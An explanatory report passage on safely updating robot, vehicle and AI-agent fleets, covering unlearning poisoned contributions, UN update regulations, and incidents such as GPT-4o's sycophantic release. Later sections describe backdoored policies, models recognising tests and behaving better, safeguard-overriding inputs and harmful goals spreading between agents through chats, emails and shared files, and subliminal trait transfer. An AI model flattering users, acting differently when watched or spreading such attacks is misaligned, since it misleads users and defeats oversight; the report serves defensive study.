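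The server therefore asks the honest sites for exact changes in the first rounds, at regular intervals, in the last rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. If there are 1,000 rounds and the server asks for exact changes in the first 20, every tenth one after that and the last 5, the sites do about 12% of the work of full retraining. In Cao and colleagues' tests on four classification datasets, the recovered models were about as accurate as retrained ones and about as free of the attack.

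These savings depend on a large archive. Storing 1,000 rounds of updates from 96 robots takes about 23 terabytes with the small π0.5 update and about 695 terabytes with the full one. The method can't be used with secure aggregation, which hides individual changes from the server. Its mathematical guarantee assumes an error surface with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have. FedRecover also doesn't identify the bad contributors, so any that staff miss will still affect the recovered policy.

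### Unlearning one contributor's influence

Federated unlearning is the general name for removing a contributor's influence without full retraining. Subtracting everything the contributor sent takes the least computation, but it gives the wrong result because the other sites' updates also changed in response to the attack. Suppose the weight above stood at 9, an attacker pushed it down to 5, and the honest sites then brought it back to 9. Subtracting the attacker's −4 would give 13, which is further from the correct value of 10 than leaving the weight at 9.

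*Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation* (2022) subtracts the malicious site's changes from the model, then repairs the damage by training the model to imitate the old model's outputs on other data. The server can do this without the sites' help. Those data don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the old model shouldn't pass the backdoor on. *FedEraser* (2021) instead reuses the sizes of the honest sites' stored changes and has those sites train briefly to correct the changes' directions. It took about a quarter as long as retraining.

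| Method | What the operator must have kept | Work for the sites | Confidence that the influence is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from a clean checkpoint | An early enough checkpoint; recordings, or sites that still have theirs | Every round since the checkpoint (none if recordings are pooled) | High, if staff found every bad contribution |
| FedRecover | Every site's change in every round | About 12% of full retraining in the example | Fair; depends on the estimates |
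| *FedEraser* | Honest sites' changes at intervals | Short training bursts | Fair to low |
| Subtraction and imitation | The bad contributor's changes | None | Low |

Checking that the influence has gone is harder than removing it. If staff know the trigger, they can test the repaired policy with it. Such a test showed that further training on clean demonstrations barely reduced the backdoor that Huang and colleagues planted in a robot policy.

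Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a large computing budget. In one test, they added known random noise to some training examples, then checked after unlearning whether the model still responded more to that noise than to fresh noise. A robot operator could prepare for a similar test by adding harmless marks to some recordings before training, though removing a mark that is easy to unlearn would not prove that a more persistent backdoor was also gone.

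An outsider cannot settle the question by inspecting the weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with or without a given example can produce the same weights. A signed record of how the operator produced the repaired policy, including the checkpoint and the list of recordings, is better evidence. That favours retraining whenever feasible. For a policy that moves heavy machinery, the faster methods are more useful as a stopgap, or for an ordinary fault when staff can test directly that it is gone.

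### Readmitting robots and contributors

A repaired policy is a new release and has to go through the same tests and stages as any other. Staff should first add the incident to the regression suite. A reasonable minimum for monitoring the repaired policy is three times the faulty policy's average time between failures, because a repair that changed nothing would have only a 5% chance of running that long without an incident.

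Waymo's freeway fault shows that a repair can seem complete before it is. The company lifted its first restrictions after the April incidents, and seven cars entered a construction zone on 18 May. It installed new software on all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The next construction-zone entry that California's regulator cited came on 5 November, more than four months later. Construction zones vary so much that robot-days or miles alone are a poor measure of whether a repair works. A better condition for returning to service would count successful encounters with closed ramps, coned-off lanes and roadworks at night. California's restriction will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Meanwhile, the company is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

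Baidu's return in Wuhan was more gradual. FintecDaily reported that cars reappeared in outlying districts in August, four months after the stoppage, and stayed away from the busiest central roads. Starting where a stopped car does the least harm is sensible, but without a published cause, outsiders cannot judge whether the cars would behave differently if they lost their connection again.

If an intruder has controlled a robot, staff should, besides installing the new policy, reinstall all its software from a trusted copy, replace its cryptographic keys, check that it started with approved programs, and recalibrate its cameras and joints. If the intruder could have altered the start-up program, staff may have to replace the robot's computer.

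Operators should restore a robot's permission to work separately from its permission to contribute training data. A readmitted robot can start packing boxes under supervision while the server keeps its recordings out of training. If those recordings agree with what other robots do in the same situations, the operator can add them to training gradually, with a low cap at first. A contributor that deliberately sent poisoned data should stay excluded, along with any new accounts linked to the same machines or owner.

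## What vehicle rules require of software updates

A warehouse operator can mostly choose which of these precautions to take, but in Europe, Japan and China a regulator examines how a car maker updates its vehicles before the company may sell them. The main international rules are two UN regulations, No. 156 on software updates and No. 155 on cybersecurity. Countries apply them under a 1958 agreement on type approval, in which an authority approves a design and the approval covers every vehicle built to it. The EU has required all new cars to comply with both regulations since July 2024.

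### The certified management system

Regulation 156 first requires a manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures it uses to prepare and deliver updates. According to the text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the certificate lasts at most three years, and the approval authority may check at any time that the manufacturer still complies. The authority also tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented.

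The manufacturer must have procedures to identify every software version in an approved system, the vehicles an update is meant for, and any other systems that depend on the updated one. Before release, it must check the update against each target vehicle's last known hardware and software. It must also show that it protects updates from tampering and uses appropriate methods to test software.

New policy weights count as software under these rules even if the program code stays the same. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, and its definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters. A car maker therefore could not exempt weights from its update procedures by calling them configuration data, the way CrowdStrike did with its rule files.

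### The number that ties software to an approval

Regulation 156 uses an identification number, the RXSWIN, to let inspectors check whether a car's software still matches its type approval. Each RXSWIN covers all the software relevant to one UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so the software relevant to Regulation 79 on steering has an RX79SWIN, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* explains. Inspectors can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions and their hashes or similar check values.

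The RXSWIN changes only if an update leads to an extended or new type approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different policies if the manufacturer decided that the newer policy did not affect the approval. To know which policy a car is running, an auditor also has to check the version and hash.

The original UN R156 let manufacturers declare software versions instead of storing software identification numbers (RXSWINs) on the car. In November 2025, governments adopted a new version, the 01 series of amendments, by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A paper from the UN's software-update task force interprets the new version as requiring an RXSWIN for every regulation that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates to the system concerned. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) describes an early draft that would have let countries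 phase out new registrations of vehicles without RXSWINs by 2028. Manufacturers should check the UN's status document for the final dates, which may differ from the draft's.

Regulators want these numbers because a car has to comply throughout its life, and its software may change many times after the sale. In February 2026, OICA, the international association of car makers, doubted that adding RXSWIN provisions to every UN regulation would help much. It also warned that the provisions could create circular references with Regulation 156, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports. France, which had reviewed the regulations concerned, replied that the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules had asked for the changes.

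### Installing the update safely

The vehicle must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates well enough to "reasonably prevent" tampering and invalid updates. The regulation does not require a particular signing scheme, so a manufacturer could use Uptane or show that another design works.

If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, in which it operates without unreasonable risk. It may start installing an update only when it has enough power to finish and, if necessary, recover. If installing while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it prevents the vehicle from being driven during the installation. If the update needs a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, a qualified person must be present or in control of the process.

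This duty to recover covers installations that go wrong, but it does not clearly cover an update that installs correctly and then makes the car drive badly. An auditor should ask separately how the company would withdraw such an update.

Before installation, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user the update's purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long installation should take, which functions will be unavailable in the meantime, and how to install the update safely. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what changed. For a robotaxi, the "user" can be an employee of the fleet manager, so these notices need not go to passengers.

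### Following one retrained policy

Suppose a manufacturer retrains a policy that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, a kind of system that UN Regulation 171 covers. The new weights make the car slow down earlier when another vehicle cuts in. The sensors, program code and advertised functions stay the same.

The manufacturer first lists the approved systems that the new weights might affect. If the emergency brake uses the same network to recognise vehicles, its approval under Regulation 152 belongs on the list too. For each system, the manufacturer then asks three questions from Regulation 156:

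1. Does any entry in the approval documents need to change?
2. Do the approval test results still cover the updated vehicle?
3. Does any changed function affect the approval?

The manufacturer must also consider whether the update affects any other system needed for safe operation, or changes what the car can do compared with when it was registered.

The second question is the hardest to answer for a learned policy. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a change to one function leaves another alone. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations unrelated to cut-ins, so unchanged program code is little evidence that the rest of its behaviour is the same. The manufacturer would do well to repeat the approval tests, along with its own regression suite, on both the old and new weights.

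If the results still hold, the manufacturer can record its reasons and release the update under the existing approval. If they do not, it has to go to the approval authority, which can accept that the approval still covers the car or ask for a further test report. The authority then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.

The manufacturer makes the first decision itself, and has an incentive to find that nothing relevant has changed. An auditor should therefore examine a sample of updates that never went to the authority, as well as those that did. For the retrained policy, the file should contain these records:

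| Record that Regulation 156 requires | Example for the retrained policy |
|---|---|
| Update procedures and the standards behind them | The procedure for deciding whether new weights affect an approval |
| Configuration before and after | Computer and camera models, code version, old and new weights |
| Register for each RXSWIN | Versions and hashes of all relevant software, before and after |
| Target vehicles and their compatibility | A list of 40,000 cars, without the 600 that have an older camera |
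| Purpose and affected systems | Earlier slowing for cut-ins; driver assistance and emergency braking |
| Effect on approvals, and whether the company sought one | Answers to the three questions, with the test results behind them |
| Conditions for installation | Parked, with enough charge |
| Confirmation of safety, security and successful testing | Signed reports that name the exact package by its hash |

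The manufacturer should keep the list of training recordings with these records so that staff can trace a bad recording, although the regulation does not require the list.

If new cars have a better camera, a policy update for cars already on the road may need its own approval. A French proposal would let manufacturers apply for separate approvals for registered vehicles, with as little repeated testing as possible, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026). It would also clarify that manufacturers can extend an approval for this purpose after production ends.

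### Cybersecurity and the list of update threats

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025), as amended up to January 2025, requires a second management system, for cybersecurity. The regulation covers development, production and the years until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. The manufacturer must assess the risks, test its defences, monitor vehicles in use and report to the authority at least once a year.

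Existing type approvals stay valid if a certificate under the software-update regulation expires. Under the cybersecurity regulation, the authority must treat a certificate's expiry or withdrawal as a change to the approvals that relied on it, and may withdraw those approvals.

An annex lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. Five concern updates directly, and a sixth, the replay attack, appears under communications:

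| Threat in the annex | Required protection | Question for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or compromised over-the-air update | Secure update procedures | Can one stolen key release a policy? |
| Forged or compromised local update, such as in a workshop | Secure update procedures | Does the car make the same checks on a file from a cable? |
| Software altered before an otherwise sound update process | Secure update procedures | Does the signed hash match the one in the test report? |
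| Theft or misuse of the supplier's cryptographic keys | Secure key storage | Who can use each key, and how would the company replace it? |
| Attack that blocks genuine updates | Security and recovery measures for servers | Would staff notice cars that have stopped updating? |
| Replay of old software to downgrade a car | Checks on the authenticity and integrity of messages | What stops a correctly signed old version? |

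Regulators have disagreed about who should issue these certificates. In March 2026, Germany proposed that the authority granting a type approval should also have issued the manufacturer's certificates, after two authorities divided the work in one case and had trouble with assessment and enforcement. The UK replied that a management system covers a whole company, so the change would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. It also pointed out that the general quality standard ISO 9001 has no such rule. By May, the UK had joined Germany and three other countries in proposing the requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

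### The engineering standards behind the regulations

Regulations 155 and 156 state what a manufacturer must achieve but give little detail on how. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO/SAE 21434 as a close match for Regulation 155 and ISO 24089 as the closest standard to Regulation 156. The UN's non-mandatory guidance on Regulation 156 also refers to ISO 24089. Following the standards therefore gives an auditor good evidence of compliance, but a manufacturer must still meet the requirements of the regulations themselves.

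ISO 24089 covers the organisation, each update project, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that delivers it. In a campaign, the company selects the vehicles, confirms that the package suits them, distributes it, tracks the results and deals with failures. Canary stages would fit naturally into this process, though the standard sets no pass marks for a driving policy.

ISO/SAE 21434 gives a method for analysing threats. Suppose someone swaps the retrained weights after testing but before signing. The analyst identifies what needs protection, here the integrity of the weights, and rates the possible harm as severe because the car could crash. The analyst then traces how an attacker could make the swap, such as with a stolen employee login, and rates how feasible that is. The two ratings give a risk level, and the company can then avoid, reduce, share or accept the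 risk. A signing service that refuses any file whose hash is missing from an approved test report would reduce the risk, and the analyst would rate the threat again with the service in place.

### New UN rules for automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. One of the two texts, a global technical regulation, is a model that countries such as the US and China can turn into national law. The other, Regulation 185, would add automated driving to the type-approval system, but it was still a draft in December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. The EU already has its own approval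 rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently consolidated in March 2026.

The new UN rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer must support this case with simulation, track tests and road tests, then monitor the vehicles in service and report what it finds. These duties suit learned policies better than a single approval test because they continue after release.

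Officials are already discussing a second phase. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. It also wants a clear process for using monitoring results to trigger corrective action and a review of the approval. Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the entire driving task, need their own rules. It is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists both proposals as candidates for a work programme that runs to 2028.

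### China and the United States

China has two mandatory national standards, GB 44495 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 on software updates. They took effect for new vehicle types on 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from January 2028. Like the UN regulations, they require management systems and secure updates, but they spell out more of the vehicle tests. GB 44496 requires the user's confirmation before an over-the-air installation, whereas Regulation 156 requires only that the user be informed. GB 44496 also requires that people inside the car be able to unlock the doors while an update is installing.

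A Chinese standard for automated driving had been drafted and was going through approval by late June 2026, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard builds on the global regulation but adds more detailed technical requirements and measures to prevent misuse.

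In the US, no federal authority approves a car's software before release. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so the maker of the retrained policy could send it to every car without federal approval. If the company later determines that the software has a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. The law treats this as a recall even when the remedy is an over-the-air update, which is why Waymo issued a recall over its school-bus software.

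The American system lets a manufacturer correct a mistake quickly. Tesla began sending out a repaired version two days after its faulty beta, without having to consider whether the repair affected a type approval. But outsiders may not learn how a company tested a release until it has caused trouble. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after deployment. The guidance will be voluntary, and the agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

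### Robots that are not road vehicles

These vehicle rules don't cover warehouse humanoids or robot vacuums. Two other EU laws will cover many of these robots, but neither applied in full in December 2026.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties apply, they will also have to distribute security updates securely, free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. Separating the updates will be much easier for a robot maker that packages its policy apart from its security software. The act also covers remote processing that a product needs to work, so a policy that runs in the maker's data centre is still covered.

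The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires that safety software be protected against accidental and deliberate corruption, and that a record of the versions uploaded after sale remain available for five years. If a machine keeps learning, its safety functions must stay within the limits set in the manufacturer's risk assessment, including during a learning phase. An independent body must assess any machine in which machine learning performs a safety function.

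### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

Neither UN regulation requires staged release. A car maker with complete records could install the retrained policy on all 40,000 target cars on the same night. The list of target vehicles would work equally well for a canary group of 400, so staging would add little paperwork.

The regulations don't set statistical thresholds either. Regulation 156 requires confirmation that the update passed its tests, but doesn't specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate, so one company might confirm this after 20 trials and another after 30,000. An auditor can still challenge the first company, because its testing methods have to be appropriate.

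The new automated-driving rules avoid fixed thresholds and rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, because a few standard tests cannot represent everything a car will meet. The European Commission is now studying numerical indicators that could make monitoring more precise. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This distance is a plausible warning sign for a canary stage, but the study did not test whether it distinguishes worse software releases from better ones.

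The rules also do not explicitly require manufacturers to screen training data. Regulation 155's list of threats includes software altered before an update and supplied software designed to enable an attack, but not poisoned recordings. However, manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. Given the poisoning experiments on real robot arms, a company that trains on its customers' recordings would struggle to argue that this risk is irrelevant.

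The two regulations do not ban continual learning, but they are written for software that comes in identifiable versions. If a central trainer like the one Wang and colleagues built, which published a new policy every 50 training steps, supplied approved cars, each policy would need its own assessment and set of records. A car that adjusted its own weights while driving would fit the rules even less well, because it would receive no update package and its software would soon stop matching the hash in the manufacturer's register. The simplest way to comply is to let the fleet collect experience continuously but release only frozen, tested versions.

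A manufacturer can use its own procedures to fill many of these gaps. If it writes canary stages, numerical gates and data checks into the management system that the authority certifies, an auditor can ask for proof that staff followed them for each release.

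## Updating many AI agents that run the same model

A company that runs thousands of software agents has much the same problem as the operator of a robot fleet. In each agent, a language model plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and reads the results before taking its next step. The agents may share weights, tools, a memory and a system prompt (the standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation). A change to any of these can alter how every agent behaves at once.

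| Step for robots | Counterpart for agents | Where the likeness fails | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening recordings | Screening conversations, skills and model-written training data | Harmless-looking text can pass on a hidden trait | Supported as a need; doubtful as a complete defence |
| Combining model changes robustly | Merging agents' notes and skills | Written instructions have no median | Doubtful |
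| Testing before release | Replaying past conversations | The model may recognise a test, and its tools can do real damage | Supported for chat; plausible for agents |
| Signing the whole package | Signing weights, prompts, tools and settings together | Customers cannot inspect a hosted model | Plausible |
| Releasing in stages | Giving the new version a small share of traffic | Users may like a harmful change | Plausible |
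| Rolling back | Sending traffic to the earlier version | Downloaded copies remain, and actions may be permanent | Supported for hosted models; doubtful for downloaded ones |
| Quarantine | Cutting off messages, files and shared memory | Agents may find channels that nobody thought to close | Plausible |
| Running varied policies | Running models from different developers | Different models share many mistakes | Plausible against bad releases; doubtful against shared mistakes |

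### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user.

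The new version did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against the new version, and it released it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

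A longer trial with more users would probably not have stopped this release, because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on those ratings. A robot operator would make the same mistake by training a policy on one success label and then using that label to decide whether to release it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

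The OpenAI case is good evidence that a release gate needs a measure that training did not target. OpenAI had something like a canary group and the bad version still got through, but this is weaker evidence about staged release in general, because companies rarely publish the bad versions that their trials catch.

### Faults that reached only part of the traffic

Anthropic had a different problem with its Claude models later that year. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. On 9 September, Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Claude Opus 4.1.

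InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three separate bugs at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Such faults are hard to see in an average across all requests. Suppose a model normally gives bad answers to 5% of requests, and a fault raises this to 25% for the 1% of requests that go through one group of servers. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with an ordinary statistical test, staff would need to grade about 190,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If they compared the faulty servers with the others, they would need only about 46 answers from each. A busy service gathers exposure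 far faster than a robot fleet, but that helps little if staff look only at the average.

These bugs were in the infrastructure that serves the models, so checking only the weights would probably have found nothing wrong. The final test has to use the running service and cover each kind of hardware the service runs on. Claude runs on three kinds, according to InfoQ.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

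- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent respond faster. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
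- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. This hurt the quality of its code, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The memory bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment hid it from staff in most sessions. The system prompt had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Fortune (2026) reported that by then several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

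None of the three changes touched the weights, just as CrowdStrike's faulty rule file left its main program unchanged. This is good evidence that prompts, defaults and memory handling need the same gates as a new model. Anthropic has promised wider tests, a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the agent less capable. Signing these parts and the weights as one package would also make sense, so staff can tell exactly which combination served a given request.

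### Replaying conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with the old model's last answer deleted and having the new model write another. Replay works better for chat than for robots because a chat answer is complete in itself, while a robot's next movement matters mostly for what it leads to.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from several releases of GPT-5. For one release, it recorded in advance its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across all the releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were about tenfold. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

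Language models can often tell that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, a problem that robot policies have not posed so far. GPT-5.2 classified almost all of the conventional test material as a test, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, about the same as for real traffic (5.4%).

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. Repeating an old session with live tools could delete files or send messages again, so OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' replies. When that model had access to the original files and past tool replies, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one did little better than chance. However, these were coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, and the method may do worse with tools whose effects leave less of a record.

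### Withdrawing a model and undoing its actions

A company that hosts its model can withdraw it without anyone else's help. If it keeps the earlier version loaded on spare servers, it could in principle switch back within minutes, although OpenAI took a day to roll back GPT-4o. OpenAI changed the system prompt faster, so a prompt change is a useful stopgap during a full rollback.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can only publish a better version and ask them to switch. Some will never hear of the request, and others will have built products on the old weights. Each copy is like a robot that may never come back online to receive an update. Testing before release therefore has to catch many more of the faults, because the developer can't reliably stop a bad version afterwards.

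Even a perfect rollback restores only the model. It does not undo what an agent has already done, such as paying a false invoice, emailing a customer or deleting the only copy of a file. An operator could allow for this by delaying payments and deletions for an hour, or requiring a person to approve them, while a new version is in its canary stage. Agents also need safe stopping points. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database may do more harm than letting it finish, as may halting a robot arm that is holding a glass vial. These precautions are plausible, but none of the companies above reports testing them.

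### How far different models fail differently

Thousands of agents that run the same model share its flaws, so a single flaw can make many of them fail at once, as it can in a fleet of robots. Running several models gives only limited protection, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in a set of 71 models, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time in a set of 349 models, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions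 that both got wrong, so using both for variety would have provided almost none.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so the difference may not all be error.

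Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

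Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

One common use of variety is to have a second model check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. If the two accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

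$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, roughly the reduction Gorbett and colleagues got by pairing models from different families, cuts this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% cuts it to 6.8%. In their measurements, mixing families helped even less. Joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal signals, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An operator choosing a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

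There is still a case for using more than one model. Chen found that, when the models were equally good, a varied group did better than repeated answers from similar sources. More importantly, all four studies measured ordinary mistakes on fixed questions, not the effects of bad releases, and two developers are unlikely to ship the same memory bug in the same week. An operator with a second model ready could have moved its work there while Anthropic looked for the fault. That protection is plausible, but staff have to test every release of both models, and a prompt that suits one may not suit the other.

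### Spread through messages and shared memory

Agents that work together read one another's output, so one agent's mistake can spread to others. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the receiving agent may repeat an error, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that harmful behavior can spread like an epidemic, because an agent that would rarely invent a harmful shortcut may readily follow one presented as another agent's established plan. If this is right, tests on single agents will underestimate the danger, because they measure only how often an agent invents such a shortcut itself.

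Deliberate attacks can spread the same way. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of up to a million agents in which an input that overrode one agent's safeguards spread to others as the agents chatted in pairs. It also describes emails that made AI assistants send copies of the attack to their contacts.

The epidemic model suggests cutting contacts between agents, as it does for robots, but an operator may not know all of them. When researchers disabled agents' memory in experiments that the survey cites, some agents passed on their harmful goals through shared files instead. According to an investigation by the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research, summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated with one another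 in July 2026. Blocking a known harmful message everywhere is easier when all messages pass through one company's servers, but an agent can reword the message, which a computer worm like Code-Red could not do.

Some systems now deliberately share experience between agents. *SkillClaw* (2026) comes closest to the robots' learning loop. It gathers users' sessions during the day and turns them into skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task. At night it tests each revised skill on relevant tasks from that day, and if the new version does better, every agent has it the next morning. These tests do not justify the paper's conclusion that the shared skills do not get worse over time. A skill could improve on the day's tasks and fail on a rare one, like the policy that packed boxes better but dropped the vials. A backdoor would also pass if nobody used its trigger that day.

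In *FederatedSkill* (2026), a server merges the skills that several agents have learned, which is equivalent to the aggregation step. The robust rules for combining model changes do not work for skills, because there is no middle value between "always back up the file first" and "never back up the file". One advantage of skills over model changes is that people can read them.

Skills can also include their history, as robots' recordings should. *OpenKAGE* (2026) shares each skill's code unchanged, along with a record of its author, successes and failures. But it also merges the agents' written experience into new text, in which it would be much harder to separate each agent's contribution.

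### Spread through training data

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and faults can spread this way too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common in its responses as in others.

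The habit then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and thinks reusing the models' own output had reinforced it. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress mentions of goblins. This supports the advice that robot operators should set aside any data a fleet recorded while running a bad policy.

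OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiments worked. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal.

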